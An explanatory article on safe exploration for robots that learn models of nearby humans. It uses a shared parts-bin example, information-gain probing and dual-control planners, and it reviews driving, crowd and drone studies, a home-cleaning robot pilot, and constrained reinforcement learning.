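# Safe exploration for robots that learn models of nearby humans

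## What does a robot have to learn about the people near it, and why is learning risky?

Safe exploration is a field of robotics and machine learning that studies systems that must learn by trying things without causing harm. A robot that shares its space with people has to learn how they behave, among other things, while it is close enough to hurt them. *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) treats safe exploration as the first of three stages for a robot that will live alongside humans, followed by aligning the robot's aims with theirs and then working with them on shared tasks.

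Take a robot arm and a worker on an assembly line who pick parts from the same bin. Now and then both want the bin at the same moment. The worker is either attentive, and keeps half an eye on the arm, or distracted. When the arm reaches in, an attentive worker gives way 90% of the time and a distracted worker 30% of the time. Both figures are inventions for the sake of the example. Suppose also that while the arm is parked the two kinds of worker pick parts in exactly the same way, so that a camera cannot tell them apart. (Real people give more away than that, with their eyes for instance.)

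To use the bin well, the robot needs to predict where the worker's hand will go. It does this with a *human model*, which predicts what a person will do next, given the situation and sometimes the robot's own action. For example, the model might predict that an attentive worker gives way nine times in ten. No sensor directly measures whether this particular worker is attentive, so the robot keeps a *belief*, meaning the probabilities it assigns to a person's possible hidden traits or intentions. At the start of a shift, the belief might be fifty-fifty. Either the model or the belief can be wrong. The belief may favour the wrong kind of worker, and in a real factory the robot has to estimate the model's probabilities, here 90% and 30%, because nobody supplies them.

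When the robot reaches into the bin, the worker's reaction helps it judge whether they are paying attention. A worker who carries on is probably distracted, and one who draws back is probably attentive. But three in ten distracted workers would also draw back, so the robot should reach several times before deciding. Each reach risks a collision, because if the worker doesn't draw back, their hand and the gripper are heading for the same few centimetres of the bin.

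Engineers guard against this with a *safety constraint*, a condition that must always hold, such as a minimum distance between gripper and hand or a maximum contact force. A *safety filter* (sometimes called a shield) enforces the constraint by checking each proposed action and replacing it if it could lead to a violation. Every filter relies on an assumption about where the hand could be a moment later.

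The robot can learn passively or actively. In *passive learning*, it updates its human model from whatever it happens to observe, without choosing actions for their information. In *active learning*, it also takes *probing actions*, which it chooses at least partly because the person's response will be informative. For example, the arm might edge towards the bin before it needs a part, to see whether the worker notices. The worker may not be able to tell the difference, because reaching for a needed part and reaching as a test can be the same movement, with the same chance of a collision.

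### What the robot can learn from across the room

How much of this learning requires the robot to go near people depends on what it is unsure about. Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Intrinsic uncertainty* is about how a person moves regardless of the robot, such as which compartment the worker favours, how fast the hand travels, and how long the pauses are. *Interactive uncertainty* is about how a person reacts to the robot, such as whether the worker gives way at the bin. A robot parked on the far side of the room can learn about compartments and pauses by watching for long enough, but it can't learn whether the worker gives way, because it is never in the worker's way.

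Many models that predict people's behavior leave out the robot. Pandya and Liu call these "human-in-isolation" models. Gu and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods for safe robot learning, saying that most ignore how people and robots influence each other. They give the example of a robot crossing a public space. The robot plans a path around the pedestrians and signals to them to move aside, while the pedestrians plan around the robot and signal back. A predictor trained on footage of the same space without a robot would miss how pedestrians respond to the robot.

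Pandya and Liu tested the distinction in simulation. Their simulated person heads for a goal and avoids the robot more strongly the closer it comes. The robot begins with a wrong model of this person and corrects it over an encounter of 100 time steps. They compared three robots: one went about its own task and learned passively, one sought out situations in which its uncertainty was high, and one kept to situations it could already predict. When the robot was unsure only about the person's own way of moving, all three did equally well, because where the robot went made no difference to what it learned. When it was unsure about the person's reactions, the robot that sought out uncertainty stayed close to the person, and its *held-out error* (the human model's prediction error in situations it was not adapted on) was much lower than the passive learner's.

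"Near" here means close enough to react to the robot. Pandya and Liu also varied how strongly the simulated person responded. When the person reacted while the robot was still well outside the minimum distance, the robot could study the reaction from there with almost no loss of accuracy. When the person barely responded until the robot was inside that distance, the useful observations were in the area the safety constraint forbids the robot to enter. So a robot can easily learn about a worker who glances up when its arm moves a metre away, but it can't as easily learn safely about one who ignores the arm until it is at their wrist, who is the worker it most needs to identify. The simulation can't show which kind of worker is more common on factory floors, because it used equations in place of real people.

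The two kinds of uncertainty are also harder to separate in a large model than in a simple one. When Pandya and Liu replaced their hand-built human model with a neural network, they could no longer easily distinguish them. An engineer can't easily tell from such a network's errors which ones the robot should address by watching more and which by moving closer.

### The circularity

A robot works out what is safe partly from its model of nearby humans, and it has to act near people to improve that model. Pandya and Liu note that a robot can stay safe only with respect to its own model of the human. Their filter keeps the minimum distance with a probability of at least 99.7%, but only if the robot has correctly estimated how far off its predictions tend to be. Safety need not depend entirely on the model, since a filter can use the physical limits of human movement instead of predictions, but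 it then has to keep the robot much further back.

At the bin, the robot's belief about the worker affects which reaches the filter allows, and therefore what the robot can learn. If the worker is attentive but the robot believes they are distracted, the filter blocks the reach whenever the worker's hand is close. The worker never gets the chance to give way, so the belief is as wrong at the end of the shift as at the start. If the worker is distracted but the robot believes they are attentive, the filter lets the arm through and the worker does not draw back. The robot then corrects its belief quickly, but only through a near miss or something worse.

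When the simulation included interactive uncertainty, the robot that sought out uncertainty learned the most but also needed the most correction from the safety filter. The filter intervened about 20 times per encounter for that robot, about 6 times for the robot that learned passively, and less than once on average for the robot that kept to what it could predict.

A robot without any predictive model is in an even worse position. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. "Model-free" reinforcement learning does this without building a predictor of the system's surroundings. As Gu and colleagues point out, a robot that learns this way cannot avoid a destructive action unless it has already tried that action or a similar one. In a simulator this only makes learning slow, but near a person the first trial may cause an injury.

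### Harm now and harm later

A learning robot can hurt someone in two ways. An exploratory action can cause immediate injury, for example, if the robot's arm reaches in to see what a worker will do and the worker reacts unsafely. A bad model of human behavior can cause injury months later, when the robot acts on a wrong prediction. Reducing the harm from exploration can make harm from a bad model more likely.

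In Pandya and Liu's simulation, one robot kept to predictable situations by moving away from a person whose reactions it could not predict well. Its predictions were then excellent, because a person with no robot nearby walks straight to their goal, and the robot already had a good model of that. But its held-out error, measured in encounters where it went about its ordinary task, was worse than that of the robots that had stayed near the person. An engineer who checked only its running record would have seen accurate forecasts and very few interventions by the filter. The robot achieved that record by avoiding the person, so it would have been a poor reason to let the robot come closer.

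The same thing could happen at the bin. During a cautious first month, the arm never reaches in while the worker's hand is there, and nothing goes wrong. A manager then loosens the rule to increase output, so that the arm and the worker can use the bin at the same time. The robot now relies for the first time on its estimate of how often the worker gives way, which is not based on any observations. If the worker is injured, the new rule will seem to be at fault, although the gap in the robot's model dates from the first month.

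The need to learn about people does not by itself justify probing them. If the arm will always wait until the bin is clear, a poor model of the worker's reactions only wastes time, so there is no reason to take risks to improve it. Some of the missing knowledge may also come from recorded human behaviour, without testing anyone. The case for exploration near people is strongest where the robot will certainly work close to them later and their reactions to it will determine whether that is safe.

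### A robot cleaner in San Francisco

Robots already move among the public. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a 2026 survey of what robots can do, finds that autonomous machines deliver food in several cities, but most household tasks have yet to reach commercial use. Companies are now collecting data in homes, and the Tau Robotics pilot is a good example of how they do it.

Tau, a San Francisco start-up, began sending humanoid robots to clean people's homes in late July 2026, at $30 an hour. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (August 2026) describes a pilot open to 1,000 households. By early November the company had completed a couple of hundred cleanings. Human operators were still controlling the robots remotely, although a co-founder said the machines could vacuum and mop without help, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a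 report in *MIT Technology Review*.

According to The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026), Tau's terms require an adult to stay for the whole visit, and anyone present can stop it. The company logs video from the robot's head and wrists, depth measurements and every movement the operator commands. Tau says on its website, quoted in KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* (2026), that the video "is the training data."

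Tau relies on people for physical safety. Technicians in virtual-reality goggles see through the robot's cameras, watch for anyone getting too close, and can put the robot into a safety mode in which it lies down on the floor. In effect, the technician serves as both the human model and the safety filter. Some of the danger has little to do with prediction. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told CBS News that humanoid robots are heavier than they look, that they can fall and may thrash about as they get up, and that one could pinch a person who tries to lift it. He would not want one near a child.

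Tau has described training its robots to do chores. It has not said that it is building a predictor of how residents move or react, so the pilot shows robots gathering data among people but not yet probing them. But the company's chief executive, Alexander Koch, expects to phase out the technicians around 2028 or 2029, and the motive is obvious, since each visit now takes an hour of a trained operator's time. Gu and colleagues similarly conclude that a person who steps in can prevent catastrophes while a robot learns, but that supervising complex real-world work this way would take a prohibitive amount of labour.

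Once the technicians leave, the robot has to notice a resident who walks into the kitchen without looking, and judge whether that resident will step aside. The recordings may contain few examples of this, because if the technicians do their job, there will be few close encounters to record. In those that are recorded, residents will often be reacting to a robot whose movements a person chose, and they may behave differently around one that chooses its own.

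## How does a robot choose an action that reveals what a person will do?

To choose a probing action, a robot has to predict how much it would learn from each possible movement. The usual method combines a rule for updating beliefs with a measure of uncertainty, and the shared parts bin illustrates both.

### What one reach is worth

Suppose a robot arm reaches once in each of 100 shifts. In 50 of them it works with an attentive worker, who gives way 90% of the time, and in the other 50 with a distracted worker, who gives way 30% of the time. Attentive workers give way in 45 shifts and distracted workers in 15. Since 45 of the 60 workers who give way are attentive, a robot that sees its worker give way should raise its belief that the worker is attentive from 50% to 75%. If the worker carries on instead, the belief should fall to 12.5%, because only 5 of the 40 workers who carry on are attentive.

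After each reach, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about what kind of worker it is facing. For each kind, it multiplies its old belief by the probability that such a worker would have reacted as this one did, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. It starts the next reach with the new belief. If the worker gives way twice in a row, the robot's belief that this is the kind of worker more likely to give way rises from 50% to 75% and then to 90%.

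To compare possible actions, the robot also needs a number for how unsure it is. Engineers usually use *entropy*, which they measure in bits. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p, the formula is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the robot's belief is 1 bit when it considers two possibilities equally likely and 0 when it is certain. The *information gain* of an action is the expected drop in this entropy. To calculate it for a reach, the robot averages the drop over the person's possible reactions, weighting each by how likely it is.

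| Worker's reaction | Chance | New belief in "attentive" | Entropy afterwards | Drop from 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives way | 60% | 75% | 0.81 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Does not give way | 40% | 12.5% | 0.54 bits | 0.46 bits |

The expected gain is 0.6 × 0.19 + 0.4 × 0.46, or about 0.30 bits.

A parked robot learns nothing about whether a worker is attentive unless attentive and distracted workers look at the arm at different rates. Suppose that in any given minute an attentive worker glances at the arm with a probability of 55% and a distracted worker with a probability of 45%. A glance then raises the robot's belief that the worker is attentive only from 50% to 55%, and the expected gain from a minute of watching is about 0.007 bits. Even if each minute's glance were independent of the last, the robot would have to watch for most of an hour to learn as much as it learns from one reach,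 though watching endangers nobody.

Carrying on is the more informative reaction in the table, and also the dangerous one. It reduces the entropy by more than twice as much as giving way, because attentive workers hardly ever carry on, whereas both kinds of worker sometimes give way. With these invented figures, over 60% of the expected information gain comes from cases where the hand and gripper head for the same spot. A robot that maximises information gain does not aim for collisions, but its calculation includes no penalty for them.

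Further reaches are expected to reveal less. A second reach has an expected gain of 0.24 bits if the worker gave way the first time and 0.12 bits if the worker carried on. These gains are averages, so a particular reach can leave the robot less certain. For example, a robot with a belief of 12.5% in "attentive" is fairly sure its worker is distracted, but if the worker gives way, that belief rises to 30%.

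### Probing drivers in a simulator

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, used this calculation to choose an autonomous car's actions. The car has to find out whether the driver of a nearby car is paying attention. Human drivers sometimes do this by nudging towards the other lane to see how the other driver reacts, and the researchers wanted the car to come up with such moves by itself.

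A car can move in endlessly many ways, so nobody can list the probability of every reaction to every movement. Sadigh and colleagues used a model of human drivers to calculate these probabilities. They assumed that each driver has a *reward function*, a formula that scores actions by things drivers care about, such as staying in lane, keeping up speed and not hitting other cars. The model driver is "noisily rational", which means that an action's probability rises exponentially with its score, but lower-scoring actions still happen. At the bin, a worker for whom giving way scores 2.2 points more than carrying on would give way about 90% of the time, because e^2.2 is about 9, which makes the odds nine to one. If giving way scored 0.85 points less than carrying on, the worker would give way about 30% of the time.

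The researchers learned their basic reward function from driving recorded in a simulator, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's behaviour what they seem to be aiming for. To model a distracted driver, they then manually lowered the weight on avoiding collisions. This represents a driver who cares less about collisions, which is not quite the same as one who is looking at a phone.

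The car uses model predictive control, which means that it repeatedly plans over a short horizon. At each step, the planner searches for the sequence of movements that would leave the car's belief about the driver with the lowest expected entropy. For each candidate sequence, it predicts how an attentive driver and a distracted driver would respond and how those responses would change the belief. The car carries out the first movement, observes the driver's reaction, updates its belief and plans again. To keep the calculation manageable, the planner assumes that the human driver already knows what the car will do over that horizon.

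The researchers had this planner maximise the information gain plus a weight λ times the car's ordinary task reward, which penalises collisions. Without the reward term, it would maximise only information gain. The researchers describe the term "as a measure of safety", and it was the only safety measure in the method. They chose λ by experiment.

Subtracting a penalty for risk from the information gain is much weaker than imposing a safety constraint, because enough information can outweigh the extra risk. Suppose the arm at the bin has three options. A full reach gains 0.30 bits and carries a risk that an engineer has scored as 1. Edging forward and stopping short gains 0.12 bits at a risk of 0.2, and staying parked gains nothing at no risk. If the engineer subtracts 0.1 times the risk from the gain, the full reach scores best. At 0.3 times the risk, edging forward scores best, and at 1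 times the risk, staying parked does. The engineer's choice of weight changes which action the robot takes, even though the danger each action poses to the worker stays the same.

#### Eight drivers and a phone game

Sadigh and colleagues tested the method in three situations, in which the autonomous car nudges into a human driver's lane on a highway, brakes in front of the driver, or inches into an intersection. They began with simulated drivers who followed the model exactly. In all three situations, the probing car judged drivers' attentiveness more accurately than a car that only watched, which sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa.

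Eight people aged 21 to 26, all with a licence and at least two years of driving experience, then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove both attentively and while playing a phone game, and met both the probing car and the watching car. On average, the robot estimated the probability that the driver was attentive as 0.66 when the driver was attentive and 0.34 when the driver was playing the game.

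Those two averages combine the probing car with the watching car, so they show that the method could tell the two kinds of driver apart but not how much probing added. A separate comparison gives evidence that probing helped. The probing car's belief that the driver was attentive was higher than the watching car's with attentive drivers and lower with distracted ones, and both differences were statistically significant. Probing helped because the two groups reacted to it differently. When the car nudged in or braked, attentive drivers kept a larger distance than distracted ones, and at the intersection they slowed down and did not cross. The two groups drove much more alike around the watching car, which stayed where it was at the intersection.

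As the car's belief moved towards "distracted", the penalty for collisions made it return to its own lane, brake less sharply, or back out of the intersection. But a car that mistakes a distracted driver for an attentive one will keep nudging.

The study tested eight young people in a simulator, where a crash hurts nobody, so it can't show how drivers would react on a road. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their human model might be wrong, and it treats attentiveness as fixed, although attentiveness can change over time or because of the probing itself. They had not asked whether people would accept being probed, and they left safe exploration to future work.

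#### When watching gives the wrong answer

A robot that only watches a person can become confident in a wrong conclusion about them. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) describes a simulation in which a human driver follows an autonomous car on a highway. The driver prefers to go at 25 metres per second, but the autonomous car ahead is going at 20. After 50 seconds, an autonomous car that only watched estimated the driver's preferred speed at 19.86 metres per second, because it treated the speed of a driver stuck behind it as the speed the driver wanted. A car that alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing estimated 23.56.

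Wang and colleagues also changed what the robot maximises. Their car picks the movements that it expects to change its belief the most, whether or not the new belief is more certain. This suits a robot that might be confidently wrong, because the objective also rewards results that weaken a false belief. For safety, they too relied on a penalty with a weight chosen by trial and error. They simulated the driver with a standard traffic formula.

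### Dual control

A bonus for information rewards a robot for learning, whether or not the knowledge is useful. But a robot at a bin has parts to deliver, and what it learns about the worker is useful only if it improves its later decisions. Control theorists have worked on this problem since 1960, when the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum began to publish his theory of *dual control*, which accounts for an action's effect on both the task and what the robot will know later.

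Suppose the robot must either share the bin with the worker for the rest of the shift or always wait until it is clear. Sharing saves ten minutes if the worker is attentive but loses twenty if the worker is distracted, because the safety filter keeps stopping the arm. If the two are equally likely, sharing loses five minutes on average, so the robot should wait. But if the robot first reaches once and the worker gives way, the probability that the worker is attentive rises to 75%, and sharing now saves two and a half minutes on average. The worker gives way 60% of the time, so the test saves an average of 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5 minutes, before counting the time it takes. The robot should run the test only if it takes less time than that.

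If sharing with a distracted worker loses sixty minutes instead of twenty, sharing loses time on average even at a belief of 75%, so the robot will wait however the worker reacts to one reach. That reach still gains 0.30 bits, but the information doesn't save any time. A robot with a bonus for information might reach anyway. Two reaches could still save time, because a worker who gives way twice brings the belief to 90%, where sharing saves three minutes on average. The robot can discover this only by planning through two rounds of action, reaction and new belief.

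*Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction* (Hu and Fisac, 2022) sorts dual control methods into two families. *Explicit* methods add a term to the robot's objective to make it probe, such as a bonus for information gain. Hu and Fisac place the work of Sadigh's group in this family. *Implicit* methods instead plan over the beliefs the robot might hold in the future, as in the example of the two reaches, so the robot probes only as far as this improves its expected performance on the task. Many planners do neither. Some treat their best guess as true, and others hedge between the possibilities without accounting for the information the robot will gain in the next few seconds.

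In principle, the implicit approach gives the best possible balance between working and learning. The planner works backwards from the last step and finds, for every combination of situation and belief, the action with the lowest expected cost from there on. In practice, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five possible actions and two possible reactions, each step multiplies the number of futures by ten, so there are ten billion after ten steps. Real movements and beliefs vary continuously, which makes the problem harder.

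Whether that much computation is justified depends on how much better a robot could do if it knew people's hidden traits. Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer (2017), in *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants*, measured this for a simulated car that has to cross a four-lane freeway from the rightmost lane to the leftmost. They compared a planner that knew every driver's traits perfectly with one that assumed all drivers were the same, and the first performed much better. Planners that inferred the traits from the drivers' movements and allowed for their remaining uncertainty did nearly as well as the one with perfect knowledge, especially when the hidden traits were correlated with things the car could measure.

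Before the planner chose an action, Sunberg and colleagues removed every option that could lead to a crash, and their simulated drivers never crashed either. Knowledge of the drivers could therefore only make the lane changes faster or reduce hard braking. This is better for a learning robot than avoiding crashes only when its model of people is correct.

### Planning through future beliefs

Hu and Fisac made implicit dual control practical by sampling a few possible futures instead of considering all of them. Their planner builds a *scenario tree*, whose root is the present situation and the robot's current belief about the human. Each branch is a sample of what the human might be like and might do next, and it leads to a new situation and a new belief. The tree then branches again from each of these.

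The robot's plan affects how certain the beliefs in the tree become. If the plan has the car move closer to another driver, an attentive driver and a distracted one will react differently, so the beliefs at the ends of those branches will be more certain than if the car hangs back. The planner adjusts the robot's movements on all branches together to minimize the average cost, weighting each branch by its probability. When a more certain belief on some branch would allow a much better manoeuvre later, a movement that produces that belief has a lower total cost, so the robot makes it without being told to probe.

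To limit the tree's growth, the planner splits it only during the first few steps. After that, each branch continues without splitting, and the planner assumes that the robot learns nothing more from observation. One illustrated tree has two steps with learning followed by four without. As in Sadigh's method, the robot carries out only the first movement and then replans.

Hu and Fisac compared their planner with four others in simulated traffic. One, an explicit dual planner, used the information bonus from Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues' *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), the longer journal version of the driving work. Of the other three, which did no dual control, one used a scenario tree that ignored future learning, one acted on its best guess, and one treated the encounter as a game and inferred which strategy the human was playing. Hu and Fisac tested several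 versions of each planner, from cautious to bold, and ran each version 100 times.

In the highway test, where the robot has to overtake a human driver who may prefer either lane, the implicit planner gave the best combination of performance and safety. The explicit planner also had a low collision rate, but it drove consistently less efficiently, even after the researchers carefully tuned its weight. In one run, the robot with the implicit planner approached the human's car along the centre of the road, which let it learn more about the driver and left it room to escape. When the driver's preference switched from the right lane to the left, the robot swerved right and avoided a crash. All three planners without dual control collided in the same run. In another run, the implicit planner overtook in six seconds, while the game-based planner stayed behind the human's car for the full ten, even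 though the driver was willing to make room.

The implicit planner's collision rate stayed below 15% even in its boldest version. That is good for a comparison between planners but far too high for a robot that moves among people. The planners used *soft constraints*, which allow a plan to break the minimum distance but incur a penalty. Hu and Fisac describe two stricter options. The planner can limit the probability of a violation, or a safety filter can override the plan. *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) had already introduced a planner that predicts when such a filter will override the plan, and tested it in simulation against human driving recorded in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

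Computing time is also a problem. The simulation moved in steps of 0.2 seconds, so a planner has to finish within that time to keep up.

| Planner | Average time per step, one human | Average time per step, three humans |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit dual control | 0.478 s | 4.03 s |
| Explicit dual control (information bonus) | 0.481 s | 4.17 s |
| Scenario tree without future learning | 0.184 s | 1.37 s |
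| Best guess | 0.333 s | 0.775 s |
| Game with inferred strategy | 1.92 s | 19.3 s |

On Hu and Fisac's desktop computer, only the scenario tree without future learning was fast enough, and only with one human. With three humans, the implicit planner took about twenty times too long. Faster computers and better code have surely helped since 2022, but the tree still grows exponentially with the number of people.

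A bigger reservation is that all the humans were simulated. They followed a game-theoretic model computed with the same technique that the planner used to predict them, so the robot's human model had the right general form from the start. A human model with the wrong form can do the most damage to a planner that looks far ahead through predicted reactions, and these tests could not measure that damage.

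### From one person to a crowd

A robot in a warehouse or a shopping centre meets many people at once. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, kept the explicit approach and made it fast enough for groups. They trained a neural network to predict how people with different personalities, ranging roughly from shy to aggressive, walk through a crowd. Their robot keeps a separate belief about each person it has seen. It samples possible curved paths, predicts everyone's movements for each path, and adds up the information gain over all the people in view. The sum also includes penalties for collisions and for straying from the robot's route.

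The robot chooses whom to study without being told. If it already has a good model of one person but not of another, it turns toward the second because it expects a path near them to reduce entropy more. Planning took 0.075 seconds per step with one person, 0.192 seconds with ten and 0.463 seconds with thirty. Ji and colleagues report that the earlier method from Sadigh's group took about 0.3 seconds for one person.

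In simulation, probing reduced the error in the personality estimates by 29.2% on average and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9%, compared with a robot that used the same predictor but only watched. The advantage was smaller in a crowd. When the robot shared a ring-shaped corridor with one person, the probing robot recorded 2,029 close interactions against 82 for the watching robot, and its error was about half as large. With 100 people in the corridor, the watching robot had slightly more interactions than the probing one, and its error was only about 15% higher. People in a dense crowd constantly react to one another and to the robot, so the robot can observe many reactions without provoking them. This is good for safety, because probing would be most hazardous in a packed space.

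Neither robot collided with anyone in a test with 30 simulated people, but those people were also steering to avoid collisions. When Ji and colleagues replaced them with simulated people who moved by different rules, the robot could still tell the groups apart, but it judged people with normal personalities to be overly aggressive. A robot that makes that mistake will probably keep its distance, whereas one that mistook distracted people for attentive ones would come too close.

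Ji and colleagues also tested the method on real people, using an on-screen simulation. Twenty adults filled in a personality questionnaire and steered a dot through a crowd of other dots, one of which was the robot. The robot sorted them into two personality types with 70% accuracy, whereas always guessing the more common type would have scored 55%. The researchers had toned the robot down to keep its behaviour acceptable, and 80% of participants said they noticed no unacceptable behaviour by the other dots.

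The same adults then watched videos of simulated crowds and judged the personality of selected dots. They were right 81.5% of the time when the crowd contained a probing robot and 63.9% when it contained a watching one. In the sparsest crowds, accuracy with a watching robot was only 40.9%. So the crowd's reactions to probing contained extra information that people could use without the robot's method of inference.

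In a preliminary study with 7 autistic and 8 neurotypical participants, the researchers also lowered the weight on information the longer the robot stayed near the player, down to zero, to keep it from bothering people. The weight recovered slowly after the robot moved away. The robot's estimates differed between the two groups, but so did the groups' ages, sex ratios and intelligence test scores, so the result is weak evidence about autism. The falling weight is still a useful idea because it limits how long a robot keeps testing the same person.

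### Checking before exploring

Every method so far that adds a bonus for information weighs information against danger in a single sum. The alternative is to decide which actions are safe first, then look for informative ones among them. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) does this for a drone whose air resistance is unknown. The drone flies slowly and wide of obstacles while it has to allow for every possible value, but can fly more directly once it has narrowed the value down.

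The drone starts each planning round with a backup plan that is safe for every value of air resistance still possible and for every gust up to a stated strength. It then generates several detours that would reveal more about the air resistance and that end by rejoining the backup plan. It calculates a "tube" around each detour, which is a region certain to contain the drone whatever the true air resistance is. It discards any detour whose tube touches an obstacle or that would exceed the mission's fixed budget. It then chooses the remaining detour with the largest predicted drop in uncertainty, with a preference for short ones. If no detours remain, it follows the backup plan. Afterwards it rules out the values of air resistance that do not fit its new measurements and starts again.

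The drone still uses a weighted bonus for information to generate the detours. A badly chosen weight can lead it to suggest useless detours, but can't cause a dangerous one to pass the check.

Naveed and colleagues tested the scheme on two simulated drones. The first cut the range of possible values by 88%. Even with the detours, its objective value for the mission (lower is better) was 82.5% of that of a drone that stayed cautious throughout. The second had two unknown values and a narrow corridor to fly through. How much a robot can explore safely depends on how much room it has, and in the corridor the check rejected many detours. The drone narrowed one value by 88.8% but the other by only 34%, though its objective value was still 81.3% of the cautious drone's.

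Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) extended the scheme in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* and compared it with simpler ways of learning. They added a simulated racing car with unknown tyre grip. A lap took 245 seconds without learning, 77.1 seconds with passive learning, 77.9 seconds with a weighted bonus for information, and 76.4 seconds with the new scheme. The car with the bonus learned slightly more than the others but spent 71 seconds of its lap on informative driving, compared with 10.5 seconds under the new scheme.

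Passive learning did almost as well as the other methods tested and removed over 99% of the uncertainty, because a car gets information about its tyres every time it takes a corner. A robot arm that keeps clear of a worker gets no comparable information about the worker from its normal motion, so active exploration is more useful around people than these results suggest.

The drone's safety check covers every possible case within the stated limits, but the racing car's is statistical. The car's planner simulates each candidate manoeuvre 1,000 times and accepts it if the failure rate is reliably below a chosen tolerance. When Naveed and colleagues set the tolerance at 5% or 10%, the planner accepted manoeuvres that exceeded the limits of the car's tyres. At 1%, there were no violations during the eight-second test. The guarantee also covers only one round of planning at a time. If each of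 100 rounds carried an independent 1% chance of a violation, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

The planner checks whether exploring is worthwhile less strictly than it checks safety. It checks that a detour is expected to reduce uncertainty and that its predicted cost fits the budget, but it doesn't calculate how much the new knowledge will improve the rest of the mission. Naveed and colleagues leave that to future work. Implicit dual control attempts that calculation but requires much more computing.

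Neither study included human participants, and the tests used simulated quadrotors and a simulated racing car. The proofs assume that the unknown quantity is constant and lies within a known range, that disturbances have a known maximum, and that the robot can observe its full physical state perfectly. Air resistance fits these assumptions reasonably well, but a worker's attention can lapse from one minute to the next, and may change because the arm keeps testing it. To use the same method at the bin, the robot would need a backup plan, such as withdrawing the arm, that stays safe even if its belief about the worker is completely wrong. An engineer would therefore have to put a limit on how far a hand can travel before the arm is out of the way.

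## What do reinforcement learning and control theory say about exploring safely?

The drones and the racing car in the gatekeeper tests each had only one or two unknown numbers to find. Researchers in reinforcement learning and control theory have also worked on a harder problem, in which the robot doesn't know how its actions will change its surroundings or which actions are dangerous. Some of their methods ensure the robot can always get back to where it started. Others start with safe settings and work outwards. Still others learn a model of the surroundings and avoid anything that could be dangerous according to that model. Most of the tests used machines with nobody near them.

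### Why trial and error needs failures

Reinforcement learning usually treats the problem as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the robot is in some state, such as "gripper above the bin, hand approaching", and takes an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, without being given these probabilities in advance.

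A robot using reinforcement learning can learn what its actions lead to only by trying them, so many algorithms add a bonus for actions that the robot has rarely tried. One of them, R-MAX, treats every unfamiliar action as if it earned the highest possible reward until the robot has tried it often enough. At the parts bin, R-MAX would send the gripper in at full speed beside the worker's hand because the robot had never tried that. A penalty for hitting people wouldn't prevent the first collision, because the robot would learn about the penalty only by hitting someone.

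The robot would also learn little from one collision. Suppose that 1% of reaches at a certain speed end in a collision. After 400 reaches and about four collisions, the robot's estimate of that rate would still have a standard error of half a percentage point.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, traced the problem to the assumption of *ergodicity*, that the robot can get from any state to any other. If that is true, the robot can recover from every mistake, so an algorithm can be allowed to make many. Most proofs that an algorithm explores efficiently depend on this assumption. It holds for a computer game that restarts after each defeat, but not for a helicopter that can't fly again after a crash. They write that most physical systems would break before exploring much.

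### What a limit on average cost allows

The standard way to add safety is the *constrained Markov decision process*. Besides a reward r, each action has a cost c, and the robot has to solve:

maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, E is the expected value, and the sums run over one *episode*, one attempt at the task from start to finish. The engineer chooses the limit d. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a navigating robot that incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. Unlike the weighted penalties that the probing cars used, this constraint does not let the robot accept an average cost above d in exchange for more reward.

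But the limit applies only to the average. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a tiny problem with a limit of 0.5, in which the best policy takes the costly action half the time. Episodes with that action exceed the limit, and the others bring the average down. If a factory allowed an average of 0.01 harmful contacts per worker per shift, an arm could comply while striking the same worker once every shift, as long as it never touched the other 99.

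Setting d to zero would rule out all violations, because costs can't be negative. In most physical systems, though, some very unlikely run of events could always cause a failure, so no useful policy would meet that limit.

During training, even the robot's average cost may exceed the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method, subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight. The weight rises while the robot is over the limit, so the robot has to exceed the limit before the method starts to correct it. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) changes the policy in small steps and estimates the effect of each step on the average cost, but the estimate can be wrong.

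Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, measured how often the finished policies from CPO and PPO-Lagrangian got through a simulated task without a violation. Over ten tasks, CPO's rate ranged from 90% to 100%, while PPO-Lagrangian's was zero in four. In one of those four, a vehicle had to reach a target without breaking a speed limit. PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit every time and earned no more reward than a method that never broke it.

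ProSh, a method from Hamel-De le Court and his co-authors, gives the robot a running risk budget. If the robot's intended actions would exceed the budget, ProSh mixes in the action it estimates to be safest. This bounds the expected cost from the start of training, but the bound is only as good as the cost estimates, and individual runs can still exceed it because it applies to the average.

### Keeping a way back

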